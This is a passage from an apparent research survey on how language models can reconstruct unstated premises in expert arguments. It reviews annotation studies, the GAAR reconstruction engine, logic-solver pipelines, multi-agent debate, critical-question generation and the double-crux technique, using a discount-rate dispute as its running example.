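Hitchcock has since concluded that usually no premise is missing, because people reasoning privately are not aware of leaving anything out and follow the general principle as a rule rather than omitting it as a belief. When he sampled real arguments, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of those from scholarly books and 7.7% of those from callers to radio shows. A grader who treated every failure of strict logic as a hidden premise would therefore find one in almost every argument. Whether the principle is a premise or a rule matters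 little for a synthesis, though, because a reader can reject either.

### Schemes for content, entailment for completeness

Another way to constrain the added premise is to use the argumentation schemes catalogued by the philosopher Douglas Walton. These are common patterns of everyday reasoning, such as argument from expert opinion, with known points where they can fail. Pastor and Oostdijk based their annotation rules for political tweets on his schemes.

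One of their tweets argues that nobody had proved that Covid vaccines prevent infection, because Deborah Birx, a former White House coronavirus coordinator, says so. The annotator first recognizes the scheme, argument from position to know, which has three parts:

1. Person S is in a position to know about subject D.
2. S asserts a claim about D.
3. So the claim is true.

The tweet contains the second and third parts. The annotator adds the first part, that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines, and the scheme itself as an if-then statement, so the premises now entail the conclusion.

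That if-then statement closely resembles the trivial conditional, and Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that entailment by itself is "nearly vacuous" as a test. They use it only to check that no step is still missing. The scheme is more useful because it directs the annotator to a specific claim about Birx that a reader could dispute. An entailment check can't show that the annotator read the tweet correctly, since a misreading can also pass.

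The check also misses backing. A's argument passes once one adds the rule that projects worth more than their cost should go ahead, and the discount rate never comes up. To find it, the model has to treat the present value as a conclusion and run the same check on it. Walton's schemes may help less here, because he designed them for everyday reasoning. They probably suit the analogies and appeals to authority in an expert report's prose better than its equations.

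### Which premises are worth stating

Hidden premises also differ in kind, and the kind determines what a reader can do about them. These constructed examples show six that matter in expert disputes:

| Kind | What an expert might write | Hidden premise | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Our descendants will be able to pay for their own sea walls." | Incomes will keep growing. | Growth data and forecasts |
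| Causal model | "The minimum wage is going up, so employers will hire fewer people." | Employers already pay workers about what their work is worth. | Studies of past increases |
| Definition | "The poorest households' incomes rose, so poverty fell." | Poverty means income below a fixed amount, not below a share of the typical income. | Agreement on what to measure |
| Method | "Patients who took the drug lived longer, so it works." | Those patients were otherwise like the ones who didn't take it. | A randomized trial |
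| Scope | "The drug worked in people under 65, so 80-year-olds should take it." | Older patients respond in the same way. | A trial in older patients |
| Value | "Most of the victims are not yet born, so this is less urgent." | Harm to future people matters less. | Ethical argument |

The boundaries between types of premise are blurry. For instance, the η in the Ramsey equation is part fact and part value. Even a simpler classification is hard to apply consistently. Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, classified 50 premises that annotators had supplied for arguments about legalizing marijuana. They counted 85% as facts, 9% as values and 6% as policies, but the agreement between the two researchers (kappa) was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Graders should probably accept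 two labels for one premise.

Boltužić and Šnajder also judged that 62% of these premises were widely accepted, while only supporters of the claim would accept the other 38%. Most of the widely accepted premises are not worth a reader's time. Aristotle explained that speakers leave out what their listeners already know. To show that Doreius won a contest with a crown for a prize, it is enough to say that he won at the Olympics, because everybody knows that Olympic victors receive a crown.

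Experts leave out premises that their own readers accept, but a synthesis usually has different readers. Economists writing for economists have no reason to explain that they discount future benefits, but a town councillor reading the synthesis may never have heard of discounting. So the model has to account for what its readers know and accept, which it can do only if somebody tells it who they are.

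Pastor and Oostdijk filter more strictly. Their annotators mark a missing claim only if it takes a stance on vaccines or immigration, and ignore neutral background. One reason to focus on contestable claims comes from a study they cite of Italian campaign slogans. Voters mostly didn't challenge contestable claims when the slogans only implied them, but objected at once when test versions stated them openly. A synthesis that states such a claim gives readers the same chance to object.

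### The straw-man objection

The most serious objection to surfacing hidden premises is that it can attribute to people claims they never meant to make. A straw man is a distorted version of someone's position that is easier to attack than the real one. According to Pastor and Oostdijk, Walton and his co-authors warned that attributing unstated assumptions to an arguer risks creating a straw man, however sophisticated the method, because it always involves guessing what the arguer meant. The risk is probably greater with a language model, since it writes its guesses as fluently as its facts and the expert isn't there to correct them.

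A model could easily make this mistake with the climate dispute. Nordhaus's discount rate is higher than Stern's, so the model might write that Nordhaus believes people in the next century matter less than people today, although he based his rate on the return on investment.

The usual reply is the principle of charity, which says that the analyst should attribute the most reasonable premise that would make the argument work. Govier thinks this can go too far. Strengthening an opponent's argument, now called steelmanning, can distort it as much as weakening it does, and it presumes that the analyst knows the opponent's best case better than the opponent does. People also do reason in ways that strike others as odd. Charity without limits would mean inventing an ethical theory to justify analyst C's figure, when C had misplaced a decimal point. Charity works better for choosing between readings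 that the text supports equally well.

Conditional wording avoids more of the problem. "A's recommendation holds only if the right rate is below about 2.33%" is a claim about the argument, so it can be true even if A never thought about the threshold. Writing "A believes that the rate is below 2.33%" would instead make a claim about A's beliefs. The stated condition still has to be correct, but anyone can check it without knowing what A believes.

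Where the text allows several readings, the synthesis can include more than one. Analyst B's 4% might reflect the return on other investments, an expectation of fast growth or a lower weight on future people, and Analyst B doesn't say which in the passage. Listing all three is more honest than choosing one, and it helps the reader, who would check market data for the first, forecasts for the second and moral arguments for the third. A model could easily list too many readings, so it should include only those that would lead the reader to check different things.

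These replies only partly answer the objection. Three candidate readings can all be wrong, and a reader may take "relies on" to mean "believes" however carefully the model words it. That is one reason to mark inferred premises as inferred.

### Criteria for an annotator or judge

Someone grading a proposed hidden premise can ask five questions:

1. Does the source really leave it unstated, including on pages the model didn't retrieve?
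2. Would the conclusion, or a stated premise that another source contradicts, lose support without it?
3. Can one evaluate it without simply evaluating the original argument again?
4. Does it fit the rest of what the source says, and is it no stronger than the argument requires?
5. Could an informed person reject it?

A failure on the first three disqualifies the premise. A failure on the fourth means that it needs weaker or more tentative wording, and a failure on the fifth means that it is true but probably not worth stating. Applied to analyst A, the questions give these results:

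| Proposed premise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the project costs $10 billion and its benefit is worth $24.9 billion today, it should go ahead. | Reject | It restates the argument. |
| A project should go ahead if its benefit is worth more today than its cost. | Keep in the reconstruction, but usually leave out of the synthesis | It fills the gap, but B judges projects in the same way. |
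| A discounts the benefit at about 1.4% a year. | State, with the 2.33% threshold | It supports a figure that B contradicts, though the recommendation needs only a rate below the threshold. |
| The damage would happen without the project. | Leave out | B presupposes it too. |
| People a century from now matter as much as people today. | Reject | A's rate is compatible with other views. |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Stern's 1.4% rate went with a near-zero discount on future welfare, but if the economy didn't grow, the same rate would mean discounting future people's welfare by 1.4% a year.

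### How far annotators agree

Even trained people applying written rules disagree a good deal about hidden premises. In a 2016 study, Boltužić and Šnajder gave three annotators 500 pairs of claims from online debates. Each pair consisted of a user's comment and the general claim it supposedly supported, and the annotators wrote premises that would connect the two. On average, their answers shared only 32% of their words.

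One comment joked that if marijuana's early effects could bring world peace, the paranoia that followed would bring "WWIII". To connect this comment to the general claim that legalization causes crime, one annotator used six premises, including that paranoia causes war, that aggression is a crime and that "WWIII" stands for the Third World War. Another used only one, that marijuana causes paranoia that can lead to crime. Across the whole set, the three annotators averaged 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises per pair, and the share of pairs they refused to connect ranged from 1.2% to 14.5%.

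The 32% figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because two people can express the same premise in different words. The annotators also had almost no instructions. Nobody could check their answers against what the commenters meant, because people other than the commenters had matched the comments to the general claims.

Pastor and Oostdijk gave their annotators much more guidance and asked them an easier question, whether a tweet contains an enthymeme at all. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.516 for the 1,296 tweets that had three independent annotators and 0.459 for the other 186, which had five.

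Guidelines helped annotators agree. In the first round of training, agreement (alpha) was 0.018, which is close to chance. It rose once annotators had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion, and reached 0.454 in the third round, after Pastor and Oostdijk had defined more precisely which missing claims counted. It fell to 0.310 in the fourth, partly because one annotator's work kept deteriorating towards the end of a set. Each round had only about 40 tweets, so these figures are rough. In the main study, alpha ranged from 0.324 to 0.759 between batches under the same guidelines, mostly because different people annotated them.

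Annotators can agree that a premise is missing and still disagree about what it is. One tweet expressed outrage that officials had been caught using false data to recommend Covid vaccines for children. One annotator supplied the premise that if the officials did this, it is an outrage and something must be done. A second supplied a much broader premise, that manipulating data while suppressing scrutiny serves a control agenda and not public health. A third found no enthymeme. The first two count as agreeing that a premise is missing, although they reconstructed different arguments. The first annotator's premise also looks very much like a trivial conditional, which the guidelines exclude, so trained annotators evidently find even that rule hard to apply.

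A follow-up, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), reports that the annotators' five votes were split on 37% of tweets. That probably understates independent disagreement, because on most tweets two of the five votes came from validators who had already seen the other annotators' answers. Pastor and Oostdijk's enthymeme classifiers levelled off at a macro-F1 of about 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and increasing the training set from 300 to 1,334 tweets barely helped. The errors clustered on the tweets that people disagreed about. Pastor and Oostdijk suggest that the limit may lie in the task itself, though they fine-tuned only a small language model, and a frontier model might do better. They recommend predicting how the votes will divide instead of only the majority's answer, which is relevant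 to both training and grading.

Tweets are also very different from expert reports. Sviridova, Cabrio and Villata (2026), in *Is There Anything More Deceptive than an Obvious Fact?*, use somewhat closer material, 78 full discussions from Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Their typology sorts unstated content by how the language conveys it. An implicature is something a writer suggests without saying, an ambiguity leaves more than one meaning open, and a presupposition is something taken for granted in a sentence. They also annotated 112 short argumentative texts for comparison. They used small and large language models as baselines on two tasks, detecting enthymemes and naming the type of implicitness, and long, loosely organized discussions proved challenging. The typology could help a model detect unstated content, but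 it doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on that content, so an annotator would still need Ennis's distinctions.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the disagreement. *Finding enthymemes in real-world texts* argues that the field needs an objective standard of correctness before it automates reconstruction, and tests the idea on a single type of argument, the a fortiori ("if even the expert failed, a beginner will"). The annotators for *Enriching Argumentative Texts* reviewed one another's work and revised their own until they converged. This makes the dataset more consistent, but agreement reached that way is weaker evidence that a single right answer existed. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task avoids open-ended answers by having a model choose between two candidate premises.

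Grading a model against one reference answer is therefore a mistake. A model that gave the second annotator's reading of the vaccine tweet would fail against the first's, and vice versa. It would be better to collect several independent reconstructions of each argument, accept any that meet the criteria, and record how many annotators endorse each one. Some answers are still wrong, such as a premise that contradicts the text, and some cases have a single right answer, like A's discount rate.

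Judging a proposed premise also seems easier than writing one. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators completed about 7.5 tweets an hour and reported that their work got worse after two hours a day. Checking other people's reconstructions against the guidelines was considerably easier. The validators agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with one another. This may be partly because the validators had seen the annotators' answers, so a judge should read the source and note its likely premises before looking at the model's.

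## Recovering the premises of a single source

Once the rules for a hidden premise are settled, a model needs a procedure for finding one. The simplest is to prompt the model once for an argument's stated and hidden premises and its conclusion. More elaborate procedures add a logic solver, a second model or a round of questions. These take more work, and part of their benefit is logical tidiness that a synthesis doesn't need.

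### The GAAR engine, step by step

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces generalized automatic argument reconstruction (GAAR), a six-step method that puts a language model inside a loop of checks.

1. Detect fallacies. The model looks for errors of reasoning first, because they affect how it should reconstruct the argument.
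2. Draft a reconstruction. The model decides whether the argument is a deduction, a generalization from cases, an inference to the best explanation or an analogy. It then lists the premises and conclusion in the pattern for that type.
3. Translate the draft into first-order logic, a formal language for claims about "all" or "some" things, with a key that records what each symbol means.
4. Test and prune. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, receives the premises and the denial of the conclusion. If they can't all be true, the argument is valid. The solver then deletes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses.
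5. Translate the formulas back into English with the key.
6. Judge the result. A model compares it with the original text for accuracy (no premise distorts the text), completeness (no essential premise is missing) and parsimony (nothing is superfluous).

A failure in step 4 or step 6 sends feedback to step 2, and the loop repeats.

The engine does not apply the validity test to arguments whose logical form is faulty. One example is the argument that if there were no objective moral absolutes, cultures would disagree about morality, that they do disagree, and that there are therefore no such absolutes. The engine lists those premises and leaves the argument invalid, because adding a premise to make it valid would hide the mistake.

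Ryu and colleagues trace one argument through the whole loop. A debating handbook says that society allows contraception, that abortion, like contraception, prevents the development of a potential human being, and that society should therefore allow abortion. The first draft contained a general rule that if two practices both prevent this development and one is allowed, the other should be too. The solver accepted the rule, but the judge rejected it because it would also cover celibacy, which the arguer clearly didn't have in mind. The second draft restricted the rule to contraception and abortion, and the judge passed it.

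The solver also deleted a premise about the morning-after pill, which the handbook had included to make the analogy closer. The conclusion can be proved without it, but it makes the argument more persuasive. Pruning by proof removes premises like this one along with those that add nothing.

### What the engine gains over a prompt

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with AAR, an earlier engine, and with six models that received a single prompt. The last column gives the percentage of head-to-head comparisons, excluding ties, in which each method beat GAAR on faithfulness to the original text, so 50% means the two did equally well.

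| Method | Valid reconstructions (%) | Wins against GAAR on faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, prompt | 39.2 | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt | 40.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning, prompt | 51.7 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, prompt | 59.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, prompt | 60.8 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with maximum reasoning, prompt | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| AAR engine | 100 | 21.4 |
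| GAAR engine | 100 | – |

Both engines ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. GAAR far outperforms every prompt on validity. It modestly outperforms the same model with a plain prompt on faithfulness, by about 55 to 45, and barely outperforms GPT-5.2 with maximum reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as the faithfulness judge. A human expert agreed with 89.2% of a sample of its decisions, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as replacement judges, also preferred GAAR to all the prompts and to AAR once validity counted as well. The judges' instructions are a bigger concern here, because they defined a complete reconstruction of an argument with logical gaps as one that "captures those gaps rather than filling them". That is a reasonable definition of faithfulness, but it means that the last column can't show which method fills the gaps best.

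### Why validity proves little

An engine that repeats until a solver finds the argument valid should end up with valid arguments. In step 4, GAAR's prompt also includes an instruction to add any formal premise that the proof still lacks. The 100% validity rate therefore mostly reflects the stopping rule.

AAR's results show that a valid reconstruction can still be unfaithful. AAR uses the same solver and loop as GAAR, but it has one broad faithfulness check and no instructions about types of argument or fallacies. *ReviewScore* (2025) introduced AAR and applied it to critical points from reviews of AI conference papers. Every reconstruction was valid, and people rated their faithfulness at 4.5 out of 5 on average. On the more varied arguments that Ryu and colleagues used, AAR's reconstructions were still always valid, but they lost nearly four in five comparisons with GAAR's. AAR recast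 80.6% of generalizations from cases as strict deductions. It misrepresented a premise in 44.2% of its reconstructions, included an unnecessary one in 48.3% and left out an essential one in 20.0%.

Most of GAAR's improvement seems to come from its judge. A version with no faithfulness feedback won only 25.3% of comparisons with the full engine, and a version with AAR's broad check won 38.2%. Removing any one of the three criteria made much less difference. A version that replaced the four argument types with Walton's 60 schemes won 46.5%, so the four types are probably enough.

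A more basic problem is that GAAR makes non-deductive arguments valid by adding a connecting premise of the form "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This is the trivial conditional that Govier bans. The accuracy check can make the problem worse. Hitchcock advised generalizing, but the check's standard fix for an overgeneralized rule is to restrict it to the case at hand. In the abortion example, the final version says that if contraception and abortion are alike in this respect, and society allows contraception, then it should allow abortion. Anyone who doubts the argument will doubt that premise for the same reasons.

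The engine can still produce useful premises. In an argument that animal experiments save lives, it added "If animal experimentation saves human lives, then we should not ban all animal testing." This premise isolates a value judgment that an opponent could reject while accepting all the medical history. It does so because the engine split the argument into two steps, and the conditional covers only the second.

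### Analyst A in the engine

Applying the six steps by hand to analyst A's passage shows what would have to change for a synthesis. There is no fallacy to flag in step 1. A first draft might list the $10 billion cost, the $100 billion of damage prevented 100 years from now, its present value of $24.9 billion, and one hidden premise, that anything whose benefit is worth more today than its cost should go ahead. The solver accepts this draft.

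The solver then deletes the $100 billion and the 100 years, because the proof uses only the cost, the present value and the general rule. Without those two figures, no one can work out the discount rate. The completeness check might restore them, although it didn't restore the morning-after pill after that was deleted.

The judge would probably call the general rule too broad, since it would also justify a profitable fraud. The standard remedy is to restrict the rule to this project, which produces the trivial conditional. That conditional passes every check in the engine, so the loop stops with discounting still unmentioned.

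To find the rate, the model has to run the procedure again on a smaller argument, the one that leads from "$100 billion in 100 years" to "worth $24.9 billion today". Three candidates could fill that gap:

| Proposed premise | Type | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| If the project prevents $100 billion of damage in 100 years, that benefit is worth $24.9 billion today. | Trivial | It repeats the step with an "if", so a reader learns nothing about why A's figure differs from B's. |
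| Everyone should discount every future benefit at 1.4% a year. | Overgeneralized | It commits A to the same rate for a loan that falls due next year, which the passage doesn't support. |
| A's figure discounts this benefit at about 1.4% a year. | Good | It is specific to A's calculation, and a reader can compare it with other rates. |

Given the formula for present value, all three premises make the step valid, so the solver can't choose between them. GAAR's accuracy check should reject the second. To reject the first, the judge must also check whether anyone could evaluate the premise without evaluating the original step again.

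The solver can help with the arithmetic, but only if the translation keeps the numbers. If "worth $24.9 billion today" becomes a single symbol, the solver will accept a rate of 4% as well as 1.4%, whereas it can reject 4% if the formulas contain the figures.

A synthesizer based on GAAR would therefore need to keep a source's stated premises even when the proof doesn't use them, and to run a second pass on any stated figure that another source contradicts. Nobody has tested such a synthesizer.

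### When the loop is worth its cost

GAAR makes about five model calls for an argument that passes on the first attempt, and each further round can add four more. A stronger base model improves the results but costs more. By Ryu and colleagues' estimated ratings, GAAR's reconstructions with GPT-5.2 at maximum reasoning would beat those with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 71% of the time, at more than four times the cost.

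*LLM DEBATE OPPONENT* compared one-step and multi-step methods of writing counter-arguments that attack an opponent's premises. Across 100 debate topics, the one-step methods consistently did better. They kept closer to the spirit of the debate motion, carried forward fewer invented claims and avoided intermediate tasks that were difficult for the models. The best of them used a single prompt that considered stated and hidden premises together. The result may not fully carry over to recovering a source's premises, because a counter-argument can succeed without attributing exactly the right premise to anyone, but it is a reason to try a good prompt first.

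When someone is waiting for a synthesis, it is probably better to give a strong model one careful prompt, with a second prompt for each disputed figure. The full loop makes more sense when nobody is waiting and mistakes are hard to undo, such as when producing reconstructions to train another model, which is what Ryu and colleagues built GAAR to do. The loop also requires that someone has already extracted the argument. Their texts averaged about 270 words, but an expert report can run to hundreds of pages.

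### Linking premises that a solver can check

GAAR uses a language model to translate the argument into logic. Two pipelines from University College London use a fixed parser instead, which makes the translation easier to inspect. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) give DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and ask for one, two or three short sentences that lead from the premise to the claim. The parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a translator turns the graph into a logical formula.

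A strict solver would fail on ordinary wording because "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" become different symbols. So the pipeline measures how similar the phrases are in meaning and treats close matches as the same symbol. Another model flags pairs that contradict each other. Finally, a solver tests whether the claim follows.

Feng and Hunter tested this on two datasets. ARCT, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, gives a reason, a claim and two candidate premises, one of which connects the reason to the claim. ANLI gives two events from a story and two possible explanations. In one item, Jane teaches piano but spent the morning drinking coffee and reading, and the right explanation is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table shows how often the pipeline recognized that a claim followed, on 250 items from each dataset in which it did follow.

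| Linking premises supplied | ANLI (%) | ARCT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 27.6 |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 52.0 | 29.2 |
| One generated sentence | 62.4 | 48.0 |
| Two generated sentences | 66.0 | 49.6 |
| Three generated sentences | 71.6 | 56.0 |

The second row is odd because the dataset's own premises are correct by definition, yet they barely helped, while one generated sentence raised the ARCT score by about 20 points. This is probably because the formulas mostly join simple statements with "and" and "not", so a claim follows when the premises contain near-matches for its parts. The model saw the claim when it wrote its sentences and was told to finish at it, which makes near-matches more likely. If so, the score largely measures whether the premises' wording matches the claim's, and a correct premise in different words fails.

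The generation step was also switched off during the evaluation. The pipeline classified fixed chains of sentences, some written to support the claim and some not, so the results don't show how good an unrestricted model's premises would be.

*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) describes the later pipeline, which handles attacks as well as support. Feng and Hunter tested the pipeline on 420 pairs of statements from the Microtext corpus of short argumentative texts, divided equally between support, contradiction and no relation, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy was 42.6% without linking premises, about 51% with one and 55.5% with four, then fell slightly with five.

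Feng and Hunter give the language model the relation it has to explain, so the gain shows that the model can write premises to fit a given relation, but not that it can identify the relation itself. When the correct answer is "contradiction", the model writes premises that make the two statements contradict each other, and the solver then checks for a contradiction. For unrelated pairs, the model writes nothing. Even with this help, the pipeline was wrong on nearly half the pairs.

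A source usually makes clear that it is offering a reason for its conclusion, so telling the model how the two are related is less artificial in a synthesis than it sounds. The danger is that a model told to find a bridging premise will nearly always find one. If it were given analyst C's $52 billion and told that the calculation is sound, it would supply the 0.66% discount rate that C never used.

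Using a longer chain of premises also attributes more claims to the source. In one Microtext argument, the writer says landfills are a bad way to handle trash because they smell. The single linking premise was that odor is a negative environmental impact, which the writer would surely accept. The longer chain went from odor to poor decomposition, then to harmful gases, air pollution, damage to human health and inadequate waste management. Each step is easy to follow, but a synthesis that used this chain would attribute a public-health argument to a writer who had only complained about a smell. Adding steps raised the pipeline's accuracy, so optimizing for accuracy would favor the longer chain.

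These pipelines are useful mainly as a quick consistency check on short, plain sentences. They seem poorly suited to expert reports, whose premises often involve quantities, conditions and exceptions.

### Two agents choosing a premise

Sometimes a model already has a few plausible premises and has to choose. Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, had two copies of GPT-4o-mini debate which of ARCT's two candidates was the right one, for up to ten rounds. If they never agreed, the answer counted as wrong. On the 444 test items, the results were:

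| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 79.3 |
| Debate, each agent chooses its premise, speaking in turn | 86.9 |
| Debate, each agent chooses its premise, speaking simultaneously | 84.5 |
| Debate, each agent defends an assigned premise, speaking in turn | 69.8 |
| Debate, each agent defends an assigned premise, speaking simultaneously | 72.1 |

The debate worked better when the agents could choose their own side, but whether they took turns made no significant difference. The best version of the debate corrected 49 of the single model's wrong answers and got 15 items wrong that the single model had answered correctly. When the premises were assigned, the debate corrected 35 answers and got 77 wrong that the single model had right. Agents defending a weak premise made emphatic claims for it and sometimes persuaded the other agent.

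Ku and colleagues attribute the gain to agents that first disagree, then revise their views after reading each other's reasons. Raising or lowering the limit on rounds had no significant effect, which counts against longer output alone as the explanation. However, they illustrate the mechanism with individual debates and didn't compare the system with a simple vote among several independent answers, so part of the gain could come from having a second attempt.

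The result looks better than Tang and Lin's, where dissent mostly did harm. Unlike in that study, these agents disagreed only when they had reached different answers, and they had to give reasons.

For a synthesizer, debate is worth the extra computation when the text favors one of a few candidate premises and a single model can't reliably pick it. These results suggest that making one agent the advocate for each source is a bad idea. Debate is also unsuitable when the text leaves the question open. For instance, nothing in the passage explains analyst B's 4%, so two agents who must agree would settle on an explanation without evidence for it.

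Choosing from a list can also hide that neither candidate is much use. In one ARCT item, the argument is that young people's votes matter because all votes matter, and the candidate premises are "Many young people vote" and "Many young people don't vote". The reason nearly entails the claim by itself, so a reader would gain little from either premise.

### Asking what the argument leaves open

A critical question asks about something that an argument needs but hasn't established. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who says that sunscreen is unnecessary today because Dr. Smith says nobody needs it in May. Walton's scheme for expert opinion suggests asking whether Dr. Smith is an expert in skin care, what exactly Dr. Smith said and whether other experts agree. Many of these questions correspond to a hidden premise, for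 example that Dr. Smith is an expert in skin care.

Unlike a stated premise, a question such as "What discount rate does A use?" can't misrepresent the source's position. The drawback is that a model can ask any number of questions, including ones about possibilities on which the argument doesn't depend.

The benchmark contains 220 contributions to real debates, with about 5,000 questions that journalists and fact-checkers labeled useful, unhelpful or invalid. A useful question is one whose answer could challenge an argument in the text. Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked eleven models from 2024 and early 2025 for three questions on each of 34 test contributions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 56.7% of its questions scored as useful, averaged across three automatic methods. The scores are probably somewhat too low, because a question that matched none of the labeled ones counted as not useful.

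Models fail in recognizable ways. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), which proposed the task, already found that they write many questions that aren't critical at all, such as tests of reading comprehension. Others are so general that they fit any text, bring in ideas that the text never mentions, criticize an argument nobody made or rest on faulty reasoning. Half the questions from the two Qwen2.5-VL models followed one of two templates, one of which asks what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. For analyst A, some failures might look like this:

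- "How much damage does the project prevent?" is a reading-comprehension question.
- "What evidence supports the claim that the project costs $10 billion?" fits the template, but B accepts the same cost.
- "How will the project affect local fisheries?" introduces a subject that A never raised.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases et al., 2025) describes the system that won a 2025 competition using the same data. The system has two models: a Questioner, which writes eight questions, four with the relevant argumentation schemes in its prompt and four without, and a Judge, which picks the best three. In development tests with small open models, 62.4% of questions were useful when the two sets were combined, compared with 57.7% without the schemes.

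The winning entry scored 67.6% after people labeled the questions that automatic scoring couldn't match. Favero and colleagues emphasize small models that can run on a laptop, but they also entered a version with GPT-4o in both roles. This version probably won, since *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top two teams relied on proprietary models.

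Selection was the weak point. In one test with the small models, picking three of the eight questions at random gave 55.9% useful ones, and the Judge raised that to 59.3%. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%, so the Questioner nearly always wrote enough good questions, but the Judge captured only about a tenth of the possible improvement. Calvo Figueras and Agerri had the same difficulty when they asked models to label questions without human-labeled examples for comparison. The models' agreement with people was at most 0.1, where 0 is chance. *ArgBench* (2026), which covers 46 argumentation tasks, likewise found that assessing the quality of arguments was the hardest of five skills for language models.

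A more specific test of usefulness might help the Judge. The essay-writing tutor in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) reuses the Questioner and Judge, and its Judge prioritizes relevance to a diagnosed weakness, then whether the student can answer without outside research. A synthesizer could keep the first criterion, treating the disagreement between the sources as the weakness, but should drop the second, because the question about A's discount rate is worth asking even if answering it takes a search.

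That search is the best reason to generate questions early. This takes only two model calls, and the model can use each question to search the full source before it infers anything. If a search finds A's rate, the model can quote it instead of inferring it.

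## Finding the premises on which the disagreement turns

Reconstructing two expert reports can produce thirty premises, most of which have nothing to do with why the experts disagree. Some wouldn't matter even if the experts differed on them. For example, neither recommendation would change if B had put the project's cost at $10.2 billion. A reader who receives all thirty still has to identify the discount rate as the one that matters, which is most of what they needed the model to do.

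A long list of premises can hide the important one even when every premise is true. Sabien's *Double Crux* describes how someone who wants to win an argument may bury their real reason among eleven supporting points so that the other side wastes time on the rest. A model that lists every premise with equal emphasis unintentionally has the same effect.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

Sabien wrote that text for the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In CFAR's usage, a person's crux is a belief that would change their conclusion if it changed. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both. In an example from the discussion site LessWrong, two people disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One believes there are crocodiles in it and the other doesn't, and either would change their mind about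 swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles.

The discount rate is a double crux for A and B, because each would have to reverse their recommendation at the other's rate. A crux can also be one-sided. If A also believed that a treaty obliges the country to build the project whatever the economics, the rate would be a crux only for B, and a synthesis that presented it as a crux for both would be wrong about A.

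In Sabien's procedure, the two people first make their disagreement specific, preferably as a choice between actions. Each works out what would change their own mind, and they compare answers to find an overlap. Then they imagine learning the truth about that shared point and check whether their conclusions would change. They have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the conclusion. For instance, both might accept that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. For A and B, the shared statement is that the project is worth its cost only if the right rate is below about 2.33%.

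Sabien calls the technique preliminary and notes that it has had no formal study. It also relies mainly on two people who can examine their own reasons and answer questions, and a model working from documents doesn't have them. The model can still run a substitution test by replacing one source's premise with the other's and checking whether the conclusion changes. This is arithmetic when the conclusion is a present value, but for an argument in prose the model has to judge what the expert would say, and it can get that wrong.

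The test is also useful when it fails. If replacing every disputed premise doesn't change a source's conclusion, the reconstruction has probably missed a premise. Sabien gives the example of someone who supports school dress codes because they believe the codes reduce distraction and soften class differences. Shown that dress codes do neither, this person may drop the view or discover another reason they had never stated.

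### Disputes made of many small differences

Many expert disputes have no double crux. Suppose two epidemiologists, a believer and a doubter, have read the same eight studies of whether a chemical causes cancer. The believer puts the probability that it does at 73%, and the doubter puts it at 27%. They disagree only slightly about each study. Each one raises the believer's odds by a factor about 1.28 times as large as the doubter's, and over eight studies those differences multiply to a factor of about seven. If the doubter adopted the believer's reading of any one study, 27% would rise only to about 32%. No single study is a crux, so a synthesis that presented one as the crux would make the dispute look simpler than it is.

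One reply is that small differences often have a common cause. If all eight studies are observational, and the doubter distrusts observational studies in general, a single premise about method explains all eight differences. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) makes a related point about forecasters. Somebody who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" may treat questions about two different crises as nearly the same question, while somebody without that concept treats them as separate and equally important. Molly suggests having each person forecast using the other's breakdown of the problem, which shows whether they differ about the facts, how much each fact matters, or which facts go together. A synthesizer could try something similar by fitting each source's premises into the structure of the other source's argument.

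Dropping the requirement that a crux reverse a conclusion on its own also helps. A model can rank the disputed premises by how far each would shift the sources' conclusions, and if the top one shifts them by only five points, it can report that the sources disagree slightly about nearly everything. That is less satisfying to read, but it may be true. Teachers and critics of double crux disagree about how often a dispute depends on one consideration, and neither side has much evidence beyond anecdotes.

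Some premises can also change the recommendation only when combined with others. When A started with Stern's inputs to the Ramsey equation and swapped in Nordhaus's one at a time, only the change to η reversed the recommendation. The table also includes swaps of two inputs at once, and a second analyst who starts with Nordhaus's inputs and swaps in Stern's.

| Inputs swapped | Starting from Stern's (1.4%, passes) | Starting from Nordhaus's (5%, fails) |
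|---|---|---|
| Growth (g) | 2.1%, passes | 3.6%, fails |
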